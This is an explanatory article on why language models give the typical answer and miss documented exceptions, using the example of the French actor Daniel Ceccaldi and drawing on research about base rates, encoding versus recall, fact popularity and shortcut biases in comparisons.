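# When language models give the typical answer and miss a documented exception

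## What does it mean for a model to miss an exception?

Language models are computer programs that continue text. Large ones run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which many people use as works of reference. A model misses an exception when it gives an answer that would be right for most cases of a kind but is wrong for the case in question, even though the fact that makes that case unusual is on record. For example, Daniel Ceccaldi was a French actor from Meaux, near Paris, with an Italian-sounding surname. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018, answered "Italian" when asked for his native language.

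"Italian" is the default answer here, that is, the answer that is right for most members of a category (in this case, people with Italian-sounding names). Ceccaldi is an exception, a member of the category for whom the default answer is wrong. The base rate is the share of members for whom the default answer is right. A model misses an exception when four conditions hold together:

1. The category has a default answer.
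2. The case in question is an exception.
3. The training data or the prompt (the text a user gives the model) records the exception, or records enough to work it out.
4. The model gives the default answer anyway.

The third condition separates a missed exception from an unlucky guess. If nobody had recorded where Ceccaldi came from, a model that inferred his origin from his name would have made a reasonable guess, though a wrong one.

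The second condition needs care because not every mismatch between a rule and a case is an exception. In *Know your exceptions*, Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024) distinguish three kinds of mismatch. A counter-example shows that the rule is false. An error is a fault in the record of the case, such as a student's wrongly entered card number. With an exception, both the rule and the record are correct. Ceccaldi would be a counter-example to "everyone with an Italian-sounding name is Italian", but "people with Italian-sounding names are usually Italian" remains true despite his case. If an encyclopedia had listed him as French by mistake, a model that answered "Italian" would not have missed an exception.

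### How a model comes to have a default answer

Developers train a language model on a large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. BERT learned to fill in blanks inside a sentence instead, but training adjusted its weights on the same principle. A model learns facts to the extent that they help it predict text, rather than by having someone enter them one by one.

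Knowledge stored in this way is called parametric knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) defines it as what a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights, and contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which comes with the prompt. The same weights have to hold both the fact that Ceccaldi was French and the pattern that names like his are associated with Italy.

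The general pattern gives the model a prior, the probability it assigns to an answer before taking the details of the case into account. This prior can differ from the base rate, which is a fact about the world rather than the model, if the training text covers some members of a category far more fully than others.

### How strong the memory has to be

Suppose, purely for the sake of the arithmetic, that 95% of people with names like Ceccaldi's are Italian, that the other 5% are French, and that the model's prior matches these figures. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a prior with evidence about the particular case. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, writes it in terms of odds: the odds after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio, R, measures how much more probable the evidence is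 if one answer is true than if the other is. For Ceccaldi the evidence is whatever trace the weights hold of this particular man, and the sum is

odds of French against Italian = (5 / 95) × R = R / 19.

"French" therefore becomes the more likely answer only when the memory favours it by more than 19 to 1. A memory that favours "French" by 10 to 1 brings its probability to only 34%, so a model that gives its most likely answer will still answer "Italian". To reach 90%, the memory has to favour "French" by 171 to 1. This calculation shows how good a stored fact must be before it should outweigh a strong pattern, without assuming that a model carries it out explicitly.

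The threshold depends heavily on the assumed base rate, falling to 4 to 1 at 80% and rising to 99 to 1 at 99%. Real base rates for names may well be lower than 95%, since *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) notes that migration and international marriages are making names a poorer guide to nationality. The base rate also depends on the category chosen. Ceccaldi is also a Corsican surname, and Corsica is French, so the share of Italians could be much smaller among people called Ceccaldi than among people with Italian-sounding names in general.

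### When the default answer is a reasonable guess

If a user asks about a stranger and gives only an Italian-sounding name, "Italian" is the best available answer, and under the assumed figures it will be right 19 times out of 20. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation encourage such guesses, because most tests reward a lucky guess and give nothing for admitting uncertainty. With a base rate of 95%, guessing would score better on average even with a moderate penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earned one point and "I don't know" earned none, the penalty would have to exceed 19 points before "I don't know" became the better answer.

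The same answer becomes an error once the particulars are available. In an intermediate case, the training data contain the fact, but training has left only weak evidence of it in the weights, say 10 to 1. "Italian" is then the better guess given what the weights hold, but it still counts as a missed exception under the four conditions because the fact was in the training data. The definition identifies the error in the answer without specifying whether the model stored the fact poorly or used it poorly.

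### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Suppose that of 1,000 people with Italian-sounding names, 950 are Italian and 50 are French. A program that always answers "Italian" scores 95% overall and 0% on the exceptions. A second program correctly labels 25 of the 50 French people but also mislabels 30 of the Italians as French, so it scores 50% on the exceptions and 94.5% overall. Average accuracy therefore favours the first program, even though it gets every exception wrong.

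Poerner and colleagues give the example of a quiz contestant who correctly names French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, then wrongly names Italian for Ceccaldi. The contestant scores a respectable 50%, but the second answer casts doubt on the first. Jean is a typical French name, so the contestant may have guessed from the names both times.

Paired scoring avoids this problem. The tester pairs each exceptional case with a nearly identical ordinary one and gives credit only if the model's answer changes as it should. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark that scores groups of contrasting cases, gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to both members of a pair when only one "yes" is correct. That model gets 50% of the items right but none of the pairs. Ceccaldi could be paired with an Italian actor who has a similar name. A model that called both men Italian would get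 no credit, nor would one that discounted names so heavily that it called both men French.

### Famous exceptions and obscure ones

Penguins are a poor test of whether a model notices exceptions, even though they are the textbook exception to the rule that birds fly. People who write about penguins often mention that they cannot fly, so a model trained on that text can learn "penguins do not fly" as a default for a smaller category, without ever having to set aside the general rule.

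Most exceptions are less well publicized. A biographer of Ceccaldi calls him a French actor and has no reason to add that he was French despite his name, so the fact is recorded but not marked as an exception. In *LECAT*, a study of how models learn about categories, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) found unmarked exceptions of this kind in real training text. One is a hunter's remark about having to shoot "such a small moose", where the writer neither explains the animal's size nor mentions that moose are usually large. They distinguish such remarks from passages in which the context explains the missing feature, such as a description of two kitchen knives as blunt and rusted. The writer of that passage doesn't state the general rule either. A model that does well on penguins may therefore still do badly on actors, and a test made up of well-known exceptions will tend to overstate how well the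 model handles exceptions in general.

### The reverse of a well-known human mistake

Psychologists have long studied people who give base rates too little weight. In a problem Bar-Hillel used, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness to a night-time accident identifies the cab as Green, and tests show that the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds of 15 to 85, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 4, give a 41% chance that the cab was Green. The median answer among the people tested was 80%, which is the reliability of the witness. Only about a tenth of them gave an answer near 41%.

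A model that calls Ceccaldi Italian makes the opposite mistake, at least if its memory of him is good enough: the general pattern crowds out the evidence about the individual. A formula from Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, covers both mistakes. They write the logarithm of the final odds as a weighted sum,

log final odds = w₁ × log prior odds + w₂ × log likelihood ratio,

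in which Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1 and base-rate neglect means a w₁ below 1. Suppose that the memory of Ceccaldi favours "French" by 40 to 1. With correct weights, "French" comes out at 68%. If w₁ is 0, so that the base rate counts for nothing, the figure is 98%. If w₁ is 1.5, it is 33%, and the answer flips to "Italian". Halving w₂ has a similar effect and brings "French" down to 25%. Too much trust in the pattern and too little in the memory thus produce the same wrong answer, and the answer alone cannot reveal which of the two was at work.

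Models can still reason well about probability when someone asks for one. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from 2024 and 2025, that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They asked for probabilities before and after revealing that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Both models combined base rate and evidence almost as Bayes' rule requires. The small departures came largely from ignoring possible exceptions. In 99 to 100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. Doing well on such an explicit problem is weak evidence about how models answer a question about Ceccaldi, because a user who asks for his nationality does not mention base rates or ask for a probability.

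### Children who say "goed"

Language learning offers a closer human parallel. English-speaking children sometimes say "goed" for "went", often after they have encountered the right form. Linguists call this use of a regular ending on an irregular verb over-regularisation. *Errors of multiple exponence in child English* (Hein, Driemel and colleagues, 2024) examined 103,590 past-tense forms of irregular verbs in recorded child speech and found that 2.81% contained an error of some kind. The same children used correct forms before and alongside the wrong ones.

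Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, explains the errors as failures of retrieval. The child has stored "went", which normally blocks the rule "add -ed". When the child fails to retrieve "went" in time, the child applies the rule and says "goed". If so, children should make more errors on rarer verbs. Of the 19 children whose speech allowed the comparison, 18 made fewer errors on the verbs that parents used more often. Adults likewise say "strived" because "strove" is rare.

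The rival explanation, from researchers who model language with neural networks, is attraction, in which pairs such as "glow" and "glowed" pull "grow" towards "growed". Marcus found no sign of this in children, since irregular verbs that sound like many regular ones were no more prone to error than others. In *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004) doubt the retrieval account, partly because some errors persist for long periods even though the child hears plenty of correct forms.

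Both explanations could apply to Ceccaldi. Either the model fails to recall the man and answers from his name instead, or the many Italians with similar names pull the answer towards themselves. Marcus's evidence against attraction in children cannot simply be applied to a language model, which is a neural network, and a kind of attraction does appear in very small networks. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained networks to reproduce a smooth curve that was shifted upwards by 0.8 along one short stretch, the exception. Early in training, the networks had learned about 0.65 of the shift. This then fell to 0.43 while their fit to the rest of the curve kept improving, and only later recovered. The drop was larger when the exceptional examples were rarer. It was about 0.5 when they made up 2.5% of the training data, and almost nothing at 40%. One of the four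 curves tested produced practically no drop, so rarity is not the only factor. A network that fits a curve is also very different from a chatbot. Still, the experiment shows that a network can partly learn an exception and then lose some of what it learned, even when the exceptional examples remain in the training data throughout.

### Where the exception can sit

The question contains only Ceccaldi's name, so the model has to supply the exceptional fact, his nationality, from its parametric knowledge.

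In other cases, the exception is in the material the user supplies. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) has an example close to Ceccaldi's. The prompt placed a person called Li Wei in Russia, but Mistral-7B, a small open model, still answered from the name's cultural associations. A failure of recall cannot explain this error, because the prompt stated the deciding fact. The same problem arises with professional rules that have written exceptions. *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how models adapt to context, uses the term "under-trigger" for a response that applies the default rule even though the conditions for a documented exception are met. It counted under-triggers in 3.5% of the relevant responses, against 1.3% for the opposite error of invoking an exception whose conditions are not met.

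The exception can also depend on a condition of the task that the prompt does not state. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is the right answer for nearly every destination at that distance. Here the user should drive, but the model has to infer that from the purpose of the trip and the ordinary knowledge that a car must be present to be washed. *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40% on puzzles with this kind of implicit physical constraint, and attributes the failures to models not using knowledge they have.

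## Does the model lack the exceptional fact or fail to use it?

A model that calls Ceccaldi Italian may never have stored his nationality, or it may have stored it but answered from his name. Researchers call storing a fact in the weights "encoding" and producing it when asked "recall." If the model never encoded the fact, it needs more training data or a document to consult, but if it encoded the fact and failed to recall it, a different question or more time to reason may be enough.

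The answer "Italian" doesn't show whether the model lacks the exceptional fact or fails to use it. Correct answers are ambiguous too, as the quiz question about Jean Marais showed, so the earliest studies tried to work out how many of them might be guesses.

### Questions that a name gives away

LAMA, a 2019 test collection, consists of sentences with a blank, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ...". The test is closed-book, so the model answers from knowledge stored in its parameters, without documents or search. BERT's answers for French-speaking actors followed their names closely. It gave Italian for Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

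To see how much of BERT's score depended on helpful names, Poerner and colleagues removed questions from LAMA. They first deleted every question whose answer appears in its subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about people, they then prompted BERT for the language, city or country in which each part of the person's name was common, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three for either part. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

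The smaller of two BERT models scored 29.2% on the original questions, 22.3% after the first step and 20.2% after the second. The larger one went from 30.6% to 24.6% and then 23.0%. Harder remaining questions are unlikely to explain these drops, because a comparison model's score barely changed (29.1% to 28.2%). That model received no names, only a list of numbers for each subject derived from Wikipedia's text and links.

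The second drop looks small partly because it is an average over many types of question, most of which are not about people. The drop also doesn't show that BERT guessed the answers to the deleted questions, since BERT may have stored the fact that Marais spoke French. LAMA-UHN includes both people whose names mislead and people whose names suggest nothing, so not all of its questions are about exceptions.

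### Facts that other facts give away

How common each answer is also provides a clue. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained two simple predictors on a separate set of facts from Wikidata, a public database. One always gave the most common answer for the type of question and got 17.3% of LAMA right. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also considered which answers tended to go with the words in a subject's name and got 24.6% right. These simple methods work because some answers are much more common than others in LAMA. For example, "French" is the answer to 60% of its questions about native languages, and "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of its questions about continents.

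The first predictor gets Ceccaldi right because it predicts "French" for everyone. He is an exception among people with Italian-sounding names but typical of the people in LAMA, so a test of exceptions has to specify which category they are exceptions to.

Zhong and colleagues used these regularities to divide LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. A fact counted as easy if the Naive Bayes classifier or either of two altered copies of BERT predicted it. They had reset some or all of the weights in those copies to random values before training them on the separate facts. The intact BERT, prompted with LAMA's own sentences, got 41.5% of the easy facts and 24.3% of the hard ones. With OptiPrompt, a method that tunes the prompt on example facts, it got 75.6% and 33.0%. Tuning added 34 points on the easy facts but only 9 on the hard ones, which suggests that much of the apparent gain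 in recall came from learning the usual answers.

Tuned prompts could also push the model towards a default answer. With two kinds of tuned prompt, BERT placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. With a third kind, the same weights produced "Europe". In this case BERT had enough information to give the right answer, and whether it did depended on the form of the question. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and Zhong and colleagues caution that their split does not show which strategy produced any particular answer.

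### Sorting correct answers by their likely source

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, went a step further and sorted the answers of individual models. They worked with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and two sizes of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. Their method, PRISM, separates four situations:

- **Generic language modelling:** the model continues the text without stating a fact.
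- **Guesswork:** the model gives an answer of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, but does not repeat it when the wording changes.
- **Heuristics recall:** the answer is stable, but it rests on a shortcut such as the sound of a name.
- **Exact fact recall:** the answer is stable and correct, the subject is well known, and no shortcut seems to explain it.

Saynova and colleagues counted an answer as stable if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question. To get clean examples of heuristics, they invented people, since a model cannot have memorized facts about them. GPT-2 XL still answered that the fictitious Hirashima Hideyoshi was a citizen of Japan. It also answered that the fictitious Balo Windhair was a citizen of Canada, apparently because the wording of the prompt leads to that answer whoever the subject is. For examples of exact recall,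 they required a Wikipedia page with more than 1,000 views, a measure of popularity.

They then examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models store knowledge. A shortcut could explain the model's answer for 510 of them. For 365, including some of the same facts, the subject was so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorized the fact. That left about 478, or 40%, as candidates for exact recall. The true number could be higher, because the model may know a fact that it could also guess from the subject's name, or lower, because the filters miss some shortcuts.

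Internal measurements support the distinction. Saynova and colleagues scrambled a model's representation of the subject, then restored one part of the network's activity at a time to see which parts brought back the original answer. In exact recall, the middle layers mattered most, as the model finished reading the subject's name. None of the other three situations showed this peak. A small classifier trained on such measurements identified the correct situation 72 to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The models were small and old, and the examples were chosen to be clear-cut, so accuracy would probably be lower on everyday questions.

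A correct answer is stronger evidence of recall when the fact is an exception. If a model says "French" for Ceccaldi, it has gone against what his surname suggests, so recall is a much better explanation than it is for Marais. A wrong answer is still hard to interpret, and PRISM's exact recall category contains only correct answers.

### When a model gets wrong what it just got right

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) sorted wrong answers by whether the model had the relevant fact. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each question six times under a neutral prompt. If the right answer never appeared, they treated the model as lacking the fact. If it appeared all six times, they treated the model as having the fact and asked again under a changed prompt. They excluded questions that the model answered correctly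 one to five times.

The models then gave wrong answers for 4 to 24% of the facts they knew, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Prompts that contained other wrong answers led to the highest error rates, but even an instruction to be factual and precise caused some errors. With that instruction, Mistral-7B placed the Java Trench in the Pacific, although it had correctly placed it in the Indian Ocean under the neutral prompt. This looks like a missed exception, since most deep-sea trenches are in the Pacific.

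Simhi and colleagues also added a request for accuracy before the prompts that had produced errors. This corrected 9 to 51% of the errors on known facts but only 1 to 3% of those on unknown ones, which is good evidence that the two groups of errors differ in kind. It is less clear that asking for accuracy is a remedy, because a very similar instruction had caused some of the errors.

### Testing encoding and recall separately

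A model's failure to produce an answer in six attempts is weak evidence that it lacks the fact, because the question may not prompt the model to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model has encoded a fact by using prompts that resemble the text it learned from. The paper's benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking (generating reasoning text before the final answer) and collected about 4.5 million responses.

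One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the point where Paterson's name appears, and let it continue. In a second version, they added a question about the bassist after the same text. To test knowledge, they removed the article and asked four questions. Two direct questions asked for the bassist in different words, and two reverse questions named Paterson and asked for the band.

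The model answered each question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The score for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out partial and unclear responses. A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding prompts, always without thinking. It knows a fact only if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four questions. Combining the two tests gives five profiles. The table shows how the facts divided for Google's Gemini-3-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Gemma3-27B, a much smaller open model from Google.

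| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

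Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 25.8% of all the facts and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7%. Size helped mainly with encoding. Between the smallest and largest Gemma3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

Rare facts show the same contrast. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude in a later summary, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, that the bottleneck has shifted from acquiring knowledge to using it.

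### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two prompts, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. These criteria alone can make the gap between popular and rare facts wider for knowledge than for encoding. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of passing each test on a popular fact and an 80% chance on a rare one, and that the tests are independent. Then 99% of the popular facts (1 − 0.1²) and 96% of the rare ones would count as encoded, but only 66% (0.9⁴) and 41% (0.8⁴) would count as known. The gap would be 3 points for encoding and 25 for knowledge, even though the questions were no harder than the encoding prompts.

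Questions about the same fact are not actually independent, so the distortion must be smaller than this. But the direct questions alone are a better guide to cases like Ceccaldi's, where the user names the person and asks for the language. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, against 74% for the reverse questions. Even on direct questions alone, it therefore failed to recall about 16% of all the facts despite having encoded them, about three times the roughly 5% it had not encoded.

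### What thinking recovers

With thinking, models trained for it could correctly answer questions about 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, the share was at most a fifth. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as a sign that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve stored facts, because deduction from other facts should have helped more with the missing ones. In Gemini-3-Pro, thinking also helped more with rare facts, which gained 20 points, than with popular ones, which gained 11. Asking the Gemma3 models, which lack this training, to reason step by step was a poor substitute. It made them more likely to give the right answer at least once, but they gave it less consistently.

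Reasoning can help a model answer a factual question that needs no reasoning steps, and *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two causes. One is extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it answered 26.2% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without thinking. The other cause is that stating related facts helps the model recall the one in question. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first gave a wrong name. It gave the right one after listing the other kings, even when the researchers removed the statement that identified the tenth.

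Recalling related facts can also hurt a model's answer if those facts are false. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact the model had recalled was true, but only 26.4% were correct when at least one was false. On a second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

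When the correct answer is an exception, recalling true facts might still mislead a model. Recalling Ceccaldi's French films brings it closer to "French", but recalling the Italian origins of similar surnames may lead it to answer "Italian". We cannot tell from the average benefit of thinking which happens more often. Recall could probably improve either way, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not do their best reasoning for recall unless prompted or trained to.

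### What follows for exceptions

WikiProfile makes it less likely that a strong model simply lacks the fact when it misses an exception that is on Wikipedia. It does not show how often models miss exceptions, or why, because Calderon and colleagues did not set out to collect exceptions.

They had a model reject any fact that someone could get right with an educated guess. One example in their instructions is that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa, because the country can be guessed from the city. This filter removes ordinary cases, in which the default answer is right. Exceptions can pass it, but so can the many facts that have no default answer, like the name of a bassist. Nobody has labelled which of the facts are exceptions, and the grading does not record whether a wrong answer was the default one.

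Recall may well be worse for exceptions than for WikiProfile's facts in general. In the earlier Ceccaldi example, a memory that favoured the right answer by 10 to 1 was too weak to overcome the default answer. If the two answers had started out equally likely, the same memory would have given the right one a probability of 91%. But people sometimes remark on exceptions because they are surprising, and these remarks could leave a stronger memory.

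The encoding figures may also overstate how often models have encoded exceptions. The encoding prompts include all the text before the answer, which for Ceccaldi might mention that he was born near Paris. A model could then infer "French" without having stored it. The facts also come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Exceptions in a company's refund rules or a technical manual are probably much less well encoded, so the 95 to 98% should not be applied to them.

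### A test that would settle it

A suitable experiment could combine the methods above:

1. Collect people whose documented nationality differs from the one their name suggests. Match each with someone whose name suggests the right country and someone whose name suggests no country in particular, all with similar numbers of page views.
2. Ask the model about invented people with similar names, to measure how strongly it favours the default answer.
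3. Test encoding with the source text after removing clues such as the birthplace. Run the same text with an invented person, and count the fact as encoded only if the model answers correctly for the real person and not for the invented one.
4. Ask direct questions in several wordings, with and without thinking, and record whether each wrong answer is the default one.

The relevant comparison is between recall of exceptions and recall of facts about people with neutral names, counting only facts that the model has encoded. With about 270 such facts in each group, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 83% to 73%.

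If models encoded the exceptions much less often than the neutral facts, the main problem would be missing knowledge. If they encoded and recalled both equally well, missed exceptions would be ordinary retrieval failures, as in Marcus's account of "goed". If they encoded both equally well but recalled the exceptions less often, and most of the errors were the default answer, that would suggest the general pattern was pulling them toward that answer.

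## How does the popularity of a fact affect what a model answers?

In the WikiProfile tests, models recalled popular facts more reliably than rare ones. Popularity means how often people write about or look up an entity or fact, and researchers use it as a stand-in for frequency in the training data. It is a rough stand-in, because three different frequencies bear on the answer to a question:

- The subject count is how often the subject appears. For Ceccaldi, it is the number of passages that mention him.
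- The answer count is how often the correct answer appears with the subject, as in a passage that calls Ceccaldi a French actor.
- The rival count is how often a wrong answer appears with the subject or with others like it. Hardly any passage calls Ceccaldi Italian, but a great many connect similar names with Italy.

Page views track the subject count but can be a poor guide to the answer count and the rival count. An actor may appear in hundreds of cast lists that don't mention a native language. More such lists would make the actor more popular without making the right answer much easier to recall. In the odds calculation for Ceccaldi, the answer count affects how strongly the memory favours "French", while the rival count affects the 19-to-1 lead that "Italian" starts with.

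In 2022, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that contained both the subject of a question and its answer, which is close to the answer count. Models answered more accurately when this number was higher. The same year, Mallen, Asai and colleagues built PopQA, a set of questions whose subjects differ widely in Wikipedia page views. They found that the knowledge stored in models' parameters was reliable only for popular subjects, and that models needed documents to answer questions about long-tail facts, which appear rarely in the training data.

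### A formula for recall

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topic, energy, had 8.6 million papers in the OpenAlex database, and the narrowest, school dropout prevention in rural areas, had 32. SourceVerify, a checking service that Smith co-founded, compared each reference with real publications. Human reviewers examined 288 of the references and found no invented ones that the service had accepted. Each reference received a quality score between 0 and 1 that combined its accuracy with its relevance to the topic.

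For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, or weights, the scores roughly followed

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

Here P is the model's size in billions of parameters and S is the number of papers on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the predicted quality on climate change, which has about 1.2 million papers, is 0.58, because the sum inside the brackets is 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34. For school dropout prevention in rural areas, the sum is 2.73 + 0.69 − 5.19 = −1.77, and the predicted quality is 0.15. To reach 0.58 on the rare topic, a model would need about 1.9 trillion parameters, 27 times as many.

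The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in the scores. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 points. The formula fits less well for rare topics in at least one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and a design that Smith and colleagues left out of the fit. It scored 0.90 on climate change, close to the predicted 0.91, but 0.43 on rural school dropout, below the predicted 0.56.

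Smith and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of signal and noise. A network stores more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repeating a fact strengthens its signal, and a larger network has less interference. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers could not vary a topic's frequency while holding the model fixed.

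To recall an exception, a model has to overcome both background noise and a strong signal for one particular wrong answer. S is a subject count, and the formula has no term for a competing answer. If the formula were adapted to native languages, it would give Ceccaldi the same score whether his surname sounded Italian or French, so it would probably overestimate how well models recall exceptions.

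The references show something like default answers. In 236 references, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. When the model could not recall an author, it apparently used a common name instead. As models improved, they recalled famous papers first and obscure ones later. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

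### How much the newest models recall

Closed-book scores have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A harder test is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, which covers fields such as law, health, business and software. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The benchmark's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, compared with 46 for Fable 5.1. For the first version, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored slightly above 0. The questions have become harder since then, so the real improvement is larger than the difference in scores.

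The two leading models behave differently when they lack the right answer. Fable 5.1's scores imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered another 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon got roughly 59% of the questions right and gave a wrong answer to just 11% of the rest, or roughly 5% of all questions.

Declining to answer can prevent a missed exception, but only if the model has low confidence in the default answer. In the earlier example with the 10-to-1 memory, "Italian" has a probability of 66%, so a model that declined whenever its best answer fell below 50% would still call Ceccaldi Italian. Neither benchmark scores exceptions separately.

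### Choosing the more famous river

Popularity can also bias a model towards a particular wrong answer. Famous rivers tend to be long, so the more famous of two rivers is a reasonable default when a user asks which is longer. That default is wrong for the Rhine and the Pechora, a river in northern Russia. The Rhine is much better known, but it is about 1,230 km long and the Pechora is about 1,810 km.

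Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, studied comparisons of this kind for ten numerical attributes:

- the length of rivers, the elevation of mountains and the height of buildings
- the populations of cities and of countries
- the capacity of stadiums and the enrolment of universities
- the atomic number of elements, the heat of peppers and the number of followers people have on social media

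The researchers tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Each pair of items appeared in 12 prompts, which used six wordings with the two names in both orders. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller. They also asked each model for the items' numerical values in separate prompts.

Comparing the models' own numbers gave the correct ranking for a pair much more often than asking the models to choose directly. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. A lack of knowledge cannot explain why Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B chose correctly less often than some much larger models, because their numbers were more accurate.

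To find out what drove the choices, Lehmann and colleagues had to separate fame from size. People remember Mount Everest because it is the tallest mountain, so a model that always picks the famous mountain can look well informed. They therefore selected a balanced subset of the comparisons using four features. For each pair, they recorded whether the larger item

- was the more popular one
- came first in the question
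- had a name more closely associated with words such as "longest"
- was also the larger one according to the model's own numbers

Each of the 16 possible combinations appeared equally often. Always choosing the more famous item would therefore score exactly 50%.

They calculated a risk ratio for each feature by dividing the model's accuracy when the feature pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the feature pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference to accuracy.

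| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order in the question | The strongest shortcut in every model, reaching almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words such as "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Higher in larger models, reaching about 1.5 |

A ratio of 1.2 means, for example, that a model chooses correctly 72% of the time when the more famous river is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter. The effect is modest, but it appeared in models of every size. The order of the names had a larger effect, even though it carries no information about the rivers. In a single test, some of what looks like a preference for the typical answer could therefore come from the wording of the question.

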